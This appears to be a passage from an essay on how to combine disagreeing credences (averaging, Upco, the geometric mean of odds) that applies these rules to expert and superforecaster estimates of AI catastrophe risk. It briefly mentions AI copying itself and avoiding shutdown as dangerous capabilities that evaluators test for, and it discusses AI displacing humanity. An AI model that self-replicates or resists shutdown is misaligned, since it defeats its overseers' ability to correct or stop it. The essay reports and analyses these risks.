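The midpoint rule is a poor choice if the formula is supposed to agree with conditionalization. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, consider two experts, each of whom you trust enough to adopt their credence if it were the only one you heard. (You can be one of the two if you imagine yourself before either of you studied the question.) Let X and Y be the credences they will report, and suppose you plan to adopt (X + Y)/2. Once you hear X, your credence is X, and a Bayesian can't expect further information to move a credence in a particular direction. So you must expect the average to equal X, and therefore Y to equal X, whatever X turns out to be. By the same reasoning, if you hear Y first, you must expect X to equal Y.

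Both conditions can hold only if the experts never disagree. The first makes the mean of XY equal to the mean of X², and the second makes it equal to the mean of Y², so the mean of (X − Y)² is zero. No set of prior probabilities could therefore justify a plan to defer to either expert when hearing from only one, and to split the difference when they disagree.

Averaging can still give good answers. *On Difference-splitting and the Equal Weight View* (McCutcheon, 2018) restates the result for peers but adds that Bayesian updating comes close to splitting the difference in some special scenarios. One example comes from a model that Dawid and colleagues credit to Mark Schervish. Two people start out thinking that every possible bias of a bent coin is equally likely, and each tosses it 98 times in private. One gets 59 heads and should be 0.60 confident of heads on the next toss, while the other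 gets 69 and should be 0.70 confident. If they pooled their 196 tosses, they should be 0.652 confident, which is close to the midpoint of 0.65. This is because each has so much evidence about the same frequency that their shared starting point hardly matters. Forecasters have also done well with averages in practice, as *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) acknowledges before setting out the theoretical failings.

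### Multiplying the odds

Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", comes from a simple assumption about how your peer's credence depends on the truth. Suppose the probability that your peer reports q is proportional to q if the claim is true and to 1 − q if it is false. If your peer reports in tenths, for example, you might give a report of 0.8 a probability of 8/55 if the claim is true and 2/55 if it is false. The report is then four times as likely if the claim is true, and 4 is also the odds that correspond to 0.8. In general, the ratio is q/(1 − q), so the Bayesian formula becomes:

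new odds = p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q)

You multiply your odds by your peer's. Converted back into a probability, this gives:

new credence = pq/(pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The same formula follows from many other assumptions, because it depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. Even if you expect your peer to be very cautious and almost always report something close to 0.5, you should multiply the odds as long as that ratio is q/(1 − q). Easwaran and colleagues trace the formula back to George Boole in 1857.

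Upco treats both people alike, so it meets the basic demand of equal weight, but how far each of them moves depends on how opinionated they are. If you are at 0.4 and your peer is at 0.9, you both go to 0.86, so you move much further than your peer does. A peer at 0.5 has no effect on you. The two doctors have odds of about 32 and 24, which multiply to roughly 776, so they should both be about 0.999 confident in the dose. Upco also avoids the two-coin problem. Multiplying the peers' probabilities for each of the four outcomes gives 4/81 every time, so each outcome ends up at 1/4 and the tosses remain independent.

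The doctors' 0.999 depends on the assumption that their errors are independent. If both of them used the same misprinted dosage chart, their agreement would be very little evidence that they were right. The assumption also has a surprising consequence for larger groups. If every juror in a case is 80% reliable and their errors are independent, ten unanimous votes for guilt support it exactly as strongly as 1,010 votes against 1,000, because each vote for innocence cancels one for guilt. Easwaran and colleagues rightly defend this as correct under the assumption, but anyone who saw a real jury of 2,010 people split so evenly would start to doubt that its members were 80% reliable.

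### The theorem about order

Pettigrew and Weisberg offer a different argument for Upco, which starts from what happens to your other opinions. Suppose you change your credence in E to x because of something a peer said. A natural way to update your credence in another claim H is Jeffrey conditionalization, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. You keep your views about how likely H is if E is true and if E is false, and reweight them:

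new credence in H = P(H | E) × x + P(H | not-E) × (1 − x)

Suppose you read two newspaper columns about an election. You are 40% confident that candidate X will win one seat, and the first columnist says 80%. You are 50% confident that candidate Y will win another, and the second columnist says 60%. You think the results are connected, and give 0.3 to both winning, 0.1 to only X, 0.2 to only Y and 0.4 to neither. If you average with each columnist and use Jeffrey's formula to update your other probabilities, you end up 59% confident in Y if you read about X first and 63% confident if you read about Y first. With Upco, you end up at 72% either way. After the first column, Upco multiplies by 8 the weights you give to outcomes in which X wins, and by 2 the weights of the others. After the second, it multiplies by 6 the weights of outcomes in which Y wins, and by 4 the others. The order doesn't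 matter because you can do the multiplications in either order and get the same result.

The theorem is that Upco is the only rule that guarantees this, among rules that meet four conditions:

- Monotonicity: if one person is at 0.5, the result goes up as the other person's credence goes up.
- Uniformity preservation: if both people are at 0.5, the result is 0.5.
- Continuity: the result doesn't jump when a credence changes by a tiny amount.
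- Symmetry: it makes no difference which person holds which credence.

Averaging meets all four, so a defender of averaging can't easily object to them. A further assumption is that the result depends only on the two numbers, and not on the subject or on what you know about your peer's evidence. Symmetry is needed because without it you could make order irrelevant by never listening to anyone.

Pettigrew and Weisberg don't claim that Upco is always best. The order in which you consult people should matter, for instance, if a pundit takes offence and gives wild answers whenever you consult a rival first. A more serious limitation is that a rule can give the same answer in every order and still give one that the evidence doesn't support, as Upco does when two people have seen the same evidence.

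### Testing the odds rules

Another way to combine odds is to take their geometric mean, the square root of their product. The post *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends this for combining experts' overall views, partly because it beat the average and the median in the two large empirical comparisons its author knew of.

If two peers have credences of 40% and 80%, their odds are 2/3 and 4. Upco multiplies these to get odds of 8/3, or a credence of 73%. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of that product, about 1.63, which gives a credence of 62%, close to the 60% from averaging. The table also includes the doctors, Wilson's coin and Anna's two meetings.

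| Case | Averaging | Geometric mean of odds | Upco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers at 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Doctors at 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.999 |
| Wilson's coin, combining before the toss | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Wilson's coin, combining after both see heads | 0.611 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| Anna meets Beccy, then Claire | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Anna meets Claire, then Beccy | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

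The geometric mean handles the coin correctly. Seeing heads doubles each person's odds that the coin is biased, so their odds go from 4 and 1/4 to 8 and 1/2. The square root of the product also doubles, from 1 to 2. But the rule still gives the latest peer as much weight as everyone before combined, so Anna's final credence depends on whom she meets last. Cohen's remedy of keeping count works here too. If Anna gives her current odds twice the weight of the third person's, she ends at 0.5 in either order. Under this rule, though, agreement can never take two people above the higher of their credences, as in the doctors' case.

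Upco has the opposite strengths. Anna starts at even odds, and multiplying by 1/9 and 9 in either order returns her to even odds. In the coin case, multiplying the two people's odds after the toss gives 8 × 1/2 = 4, but the result should be 2. Both people doubled their odds because of the same head, so multiplying counts it twice. Upco would have given the right answer if only one of them had seen the toss before they talked.

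With two people, all three rules give the same answer about whether a claim is more likely than not. The average is above 0.5 when p + q > 1. The product of the odds is above 1 when pq > (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to the same condition, and taking a square root doesn't change which side of 1 a number is on. You therefore can't tell which rule is better by counting how often each gives the right answer. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) warns about this and uses scores that depend on the probabilities themselves, as well as decisions in which one kind of error is worse than the other.

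### Correcting for what people share

You can stop Upco from double counting if you know what the two people had in common. Suppose they both started with odds D. One then found private evidence that multiplied those odds by L, and the other found private evidence that multiplied them by M. They report DL and DM. Someone with all the evidence would have odds of DLM, but the product of the reports is D²LM, so you have to divide by D:

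combined odds = (first person's odds × second person's odds) / shared prior odds

With n people, you divide the product of their odds by the shared prior odds n − 1 times. Dawid and colleagues derive the same formula for two experts. Plain Upco is the special case in which everyone started at a probability of 0.5.

Easwaran and colleagues illustrate the correction with three friends planning a day at the beach in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time. None of them has seen a forecast, so each has a credence of 0.8, or odds of 4. Plain Upco would multiply 4 × 4 × 4 to get odds of 64, and they would become 98% sure of sunshine just by telling each other their credences. Dividing by 4 twice brings them back to 0.8. The correction also fixes the result for Wilson's coin. Someone with no other opinion would have odds of 2 after seeing heads, so dividing the product, 4, by 2 gives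 odds of 2, or a credence of 0.667.

The formula still assumes that what each person learned privately is independent, given whether the claim is true. Suppose you are at 0.8 and two friends are each at 0.6. Combining all three opinions with Upco gives 0.9. But if your friends have already combined their opinions with each other, both are now at 0.69, and treating these as separate opinions takes you to 0.95. Easwaran and colleagues suggest raising each friend's odds to the power 1/2, so that together they count as one person, which brings you back to 0.9. The product of those square roots is the geometric mean of your friends' odds, so Upco can be seen as treating two opinions as separate pieces of evidence, while the geometric mean treats them as one. For partial overlap you would want a power between 1/2 and 1, though Easwaran and colleagues know of no simple formula for choosing it.

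### Which rule to use

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) base the choice between geometric and multiplicative rules on whether people's probabilities rest on shared or private information. Upco, corrected for the shared prior, suits people who started with the same probabilities and then investigated separately. The geometric mean is safer when people have mostly seen the same evidence, or when you can't tell how much their evidence overlaps.

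Peers in the strict sense share all their evidence, so they can't apply the corrected formula to the claim itself without some care. Their judgments of that evidence may still be independent. Suppose two meteorologists know that their data support a chance of rain of either 0.6 or 0.4, and each is 75% sure that the right figure is 0.6, which gives each a credence in rain of 0.55. Easwaran and colleagues would apply Upco to the question of what the data support. The two would then be 90% sure of the 0.6 figure, and their credence in rain would rise to 0.58. It could never pass 0.6, however many colleagues agreed with them. If ten such forecasters applied Upco directly to rain, they would end up at 0.88, far above anything their data could support. The restaurant bill is easier, since the figures on it settle the answer. Two people who add it up separately make separate mistakes, so multiplying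 their odds is reasonable even though they looked at the same bill.

Averaging is exactly right in the common case where you know that only one of two figures applies but have no idea which. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a flood at 0.1 if a levee holds and 0.7 if it fails, and thinks the two outcomes equally likely. The overall chance of a flood is 0.4, the average of the two figures. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* also recommends averaging for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Two peers who have each weighed everything they know, including the chance that they are wrong, are seldom in that position.

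## Averaging estimates of AI risk

For credences like 0.4 and 0.8, averaging and the geometric mean of odds give almost the same answer. The two methods give very different answers when one credence is many times the other, and estimates of the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe often differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

### How far apart the estimates are

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic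 Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' median answers, along with forecasts from four leading AI models. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* adds the experts' answers for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The last two rows of the table come from a 2022 tournament that used the same 10% threshold.

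| Forecasters (medians) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Some prominent individuals give higher estimates. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 25%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who thinks AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

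These figures should be combined only after checking that they are estimates of the same thing. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts, who rated each of 24 AI risks as more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (International Business Times, 2026) reported an expert estimate of 20% within five years, for an outcome that could involve as few as a million deaths. LEAP's threshold is more than 800 million deaths.

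Experts and superforecasters disagree much less about AI's progress. In LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median was 80% in both groups. If it happens, experts expect it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

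The same wave repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months without anyone having to split the difference, most likely because of what the panelists saw AI do in the meantime.

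### Two attempts at persuasion

The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts between June and October. They worked in four stages, first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for good written arguments. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Hadshar reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct, or reduce it to fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of discussion and money for persuading others.

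In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants were split evenly between sceptics and people "concerned" about AI risk. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

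The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Two people who started with those medians and followed the midpoint rule would both have moved to about 12.5%. In odds, the concerned median fell by a quarter and the sceptical one rose by a fifth. Many participants said that the arguments they had heard weren't why they changed their estimates.

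Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely by 2100, with the sceptics giving it a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years.

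### What the rules make of 20% and 0.12%

Suppose two people hold the two final medians and want to combine them. Nobody in the study did this, so the results below are only illustrative. The last row uses the version of Upco that divides out a shared prior, here set arbitrarily at 1%. The right-hand column replaces the sceptic's 0.12% with one in a million.

| Rule | 20% and 0.12% | 20% and 0.0001% |
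|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 10.06% | 10.00% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 0.05% |
| Upco | 0.03% | 0.000025% |
| Upco, with a shared prior of 1% | 2.9% | 0.0025% |

The average is more than 300 times the result from plain Upco. It is also almost exactly half of the higher figure, and would be for any small risk the sceptic chose. A sceptic who spent 80 hours deciding between one in 800 and one in a million would have wasted the effort, because the choice barely changes the midpoint. High estimates also pull up the average in larger groups. When researchers asked AI experts in 2023 for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5% but the mean was 16.2%.

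The geometric mean has the opposite weakness. If the sceptic's estimate drops from 0.12% to 0.0001%, the mean falls from 1.7% to 0.05%, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero. I doubt many people can tell a one-in-800 risk from a one-in-a-million risk just by thinking about it, so this sensitivity isn't obviously an improvement.

The corrected version of Upco depends heavily on the shared prior. Its result of 2.9% looks like a sensible compromise, but a prior of 5% gives 0.6% and a prior of 0.1% gives 23%. The last figure is higher than either person's credence because the sceptic's 0.12% is above the prior and so counts as slight evidence for a catastrophe. The two groups also had no shared prior. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the thought that the arrival of a more intelligent species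 has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as humans were to large mammals on most continents.

There is still a case for 10%. If you know that one of two models is right but have no idea which, you should average their estimates, as with the levee that might hold or fail. Even a sceptic who gives the concerned group's view only a 5% chance of being right should estimate the risk at about 1.1%, nine times the sceptics' median of 0.12%. A sceptic can reply that the 0.12% already allows for that possibility. But then the sceptic must give the concerned view less than a 1% chance of being right, which is a lot of confidence about an argument that has divided well-informed people for years.

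### Who counts as a peer?

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that your own conviction should count for no more than any one peer's, and that on nearly every question you should adopt something close to an idealised expert consensus. In the main example, Adam and Beatrice are peers who have shared all their reasons, yet Adam is 0.8 confident that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 0.4 confident. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either and would settle on 0.6. Adam and Beatrice know they are peers, so Lewis thinks they should also settle on 0.6. Going back to their own reasons would count those reasons twice, since their credences already summarise them.

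Lewis concedes in a footnote that straight averaging "doesn't quite work" but expects a more precise rule to give effectively the same results. That is reasonable for estimates of 0.8 and 0.4, but not for 20% and 0.12%, where the candidate rules give results that differ by a factor of a hundred.

Modesty also requires knowing whose opinions to defer to. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s wondering whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Experts on explosives would probably have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Someone estimating AI risk faces a similar choice between deferring to superforecasters and deferring to AI researchers.

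Aryeh Englander, whose doctoral research is about quantifying such risks, faces this problem in *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*. Englander puts the chance of human-level AI within 10 to 40 years between 5% and 95%, and the chance that it would lead to catastrophe between 0.1% and 95%. Multiplying these gives a chance of catastrophe from AI developed in that period of anywhere from 0.005% to 90%. AI safety researchers know the arguments best, but they chose the field because they were worried. Many other AI researchers dismiss the arguments without considering them carefully. Englander therefore gives most weight to people who have clearly thought about the other side, especially when they disagree with their close associates, and to points that one side concedes. This seems wiser than averaging everyone's estimates, though it takes a good deal of judgment about the arguments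 themselves. *how modest should you be* defends using such judgment, on the grounds that reasons bearing directly on the question may properly affect your credence, if only through your choice of peers.

Track records might offer a more neutral test. By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that language models went on to achieve on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks, while superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Experts had given an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%, to an AI performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical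 Olympiad by July 2025. Across these four outcomes, the experts' probabilities averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters' 9.7%.

If these were four independent tests, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in AI, so odds closer to 2.5 to 1 are more reasonable. That is a reason to trust the experts more on how quickly AI will advance, but a much weaker reason to trust them on what happens afterwards. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The shared assumption narrowed the ratio between the medians only from about nine to six. Across all participants, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with views about long-run risk.

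The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that track records could ever show whose estimates of AI risk are better. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who knows it too but never reports less than 1%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first score better. The number is so large partly because the two forecast different events, most of which aren't rare. If both forecast the same events, all with probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough, but nobody has a thousand past events that resemble an AI catastrophe. AI forecasters face the same problem. They now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) notes in *The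 AI Forecasting Agenda* that we don't yet know how quickly this success fades on unusual ones.

The two groups in the 2023 study may not be peers in Elga's sense. Like Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and most of what bears on it, they disagree about many related questions: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They also differ over whether to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. If each group sets all these disagreements aside, it has little left by which to judge how reliable the other is. The equal weight rule then doesn't determine how far either group should move, and neither has a special reason to adopt the midpoint.

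Unlike Ann and Beth, they can wait for some of the answers. One of their best questions was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected one of the top questions to close the gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points, or about 5%.

### Second-hand opinions and unrepresentative company

Even when you have found your peers, other people's credences may have influenced theirs. Published estimates of AI risk are especially prone to the double counting that made it hard for Anna to keep a running average. If ten people say 10% partly because they have heard that the others say 10%, you have far fewer than ten independent opinions. Reciprocal scoring pays people to predict one another's figures. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament's published medians now give future participants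 an obvious number to start from. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

Lewis proposes that people keep two credences, one "by my lights" and one "all things considered", and normally report the first. This would help a lot if people did it. But most public estimates don't specify which kind they are, and someone who has spent years among AI researchers may be unable to say what they would think without those researchers' influence.

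The people you happen to meet are also a poor sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on the subject and found that, before the event began, the median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. The median among AI researchers, answering a similar question in 2023, was 5%. If you arrived with an estimate of 5% and split the difference in turn with three people who were each at 50%, you would leave at 44%. Keeping a running average would still take you to 39%, because it corrects for the order in which you meet people but not for who came.

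The same problem affects the 10% midpoint between the two groups in the 2023 study. The organisers recruited 11 people on each side because they disagreed. With 20 people at 0.12% and two at 20%, the average would have been 1.9%. Neither average shows what informed people in general believe.

### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better sampling would help much. They argue that a probability can persuade a sceptic if it comes from past cases, as in car insurance, or from a well-tested theory. Astronomers have some of both for asteroid risk, because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so they rely on their own judgment, and combining many such judgments won't remove a bias that they share. Governments owe the public an explanation for burdensome restrictions, and a number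 without a method behind it isn't an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor would not defer to the AI safety community, which they consider insular and alarmist.

Their warning about false precision seems right, especially for a midpoint that depends almost entirely on one side's guess. Some of their other conclusions are harder to accept. They would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose, but the resolved AI questions, if anything, favor the experts. They also say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, governments should also want policies that help if it is high.

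Harford instead objects that even an accurate number may not help anyone decide what to do. A mainframe manufacturer once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government could know the chance of catastrophe without knowing which safeguards would work.

People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on the probability. Hadshar reports that the 2022 participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among risks to humanity. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, although the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'.
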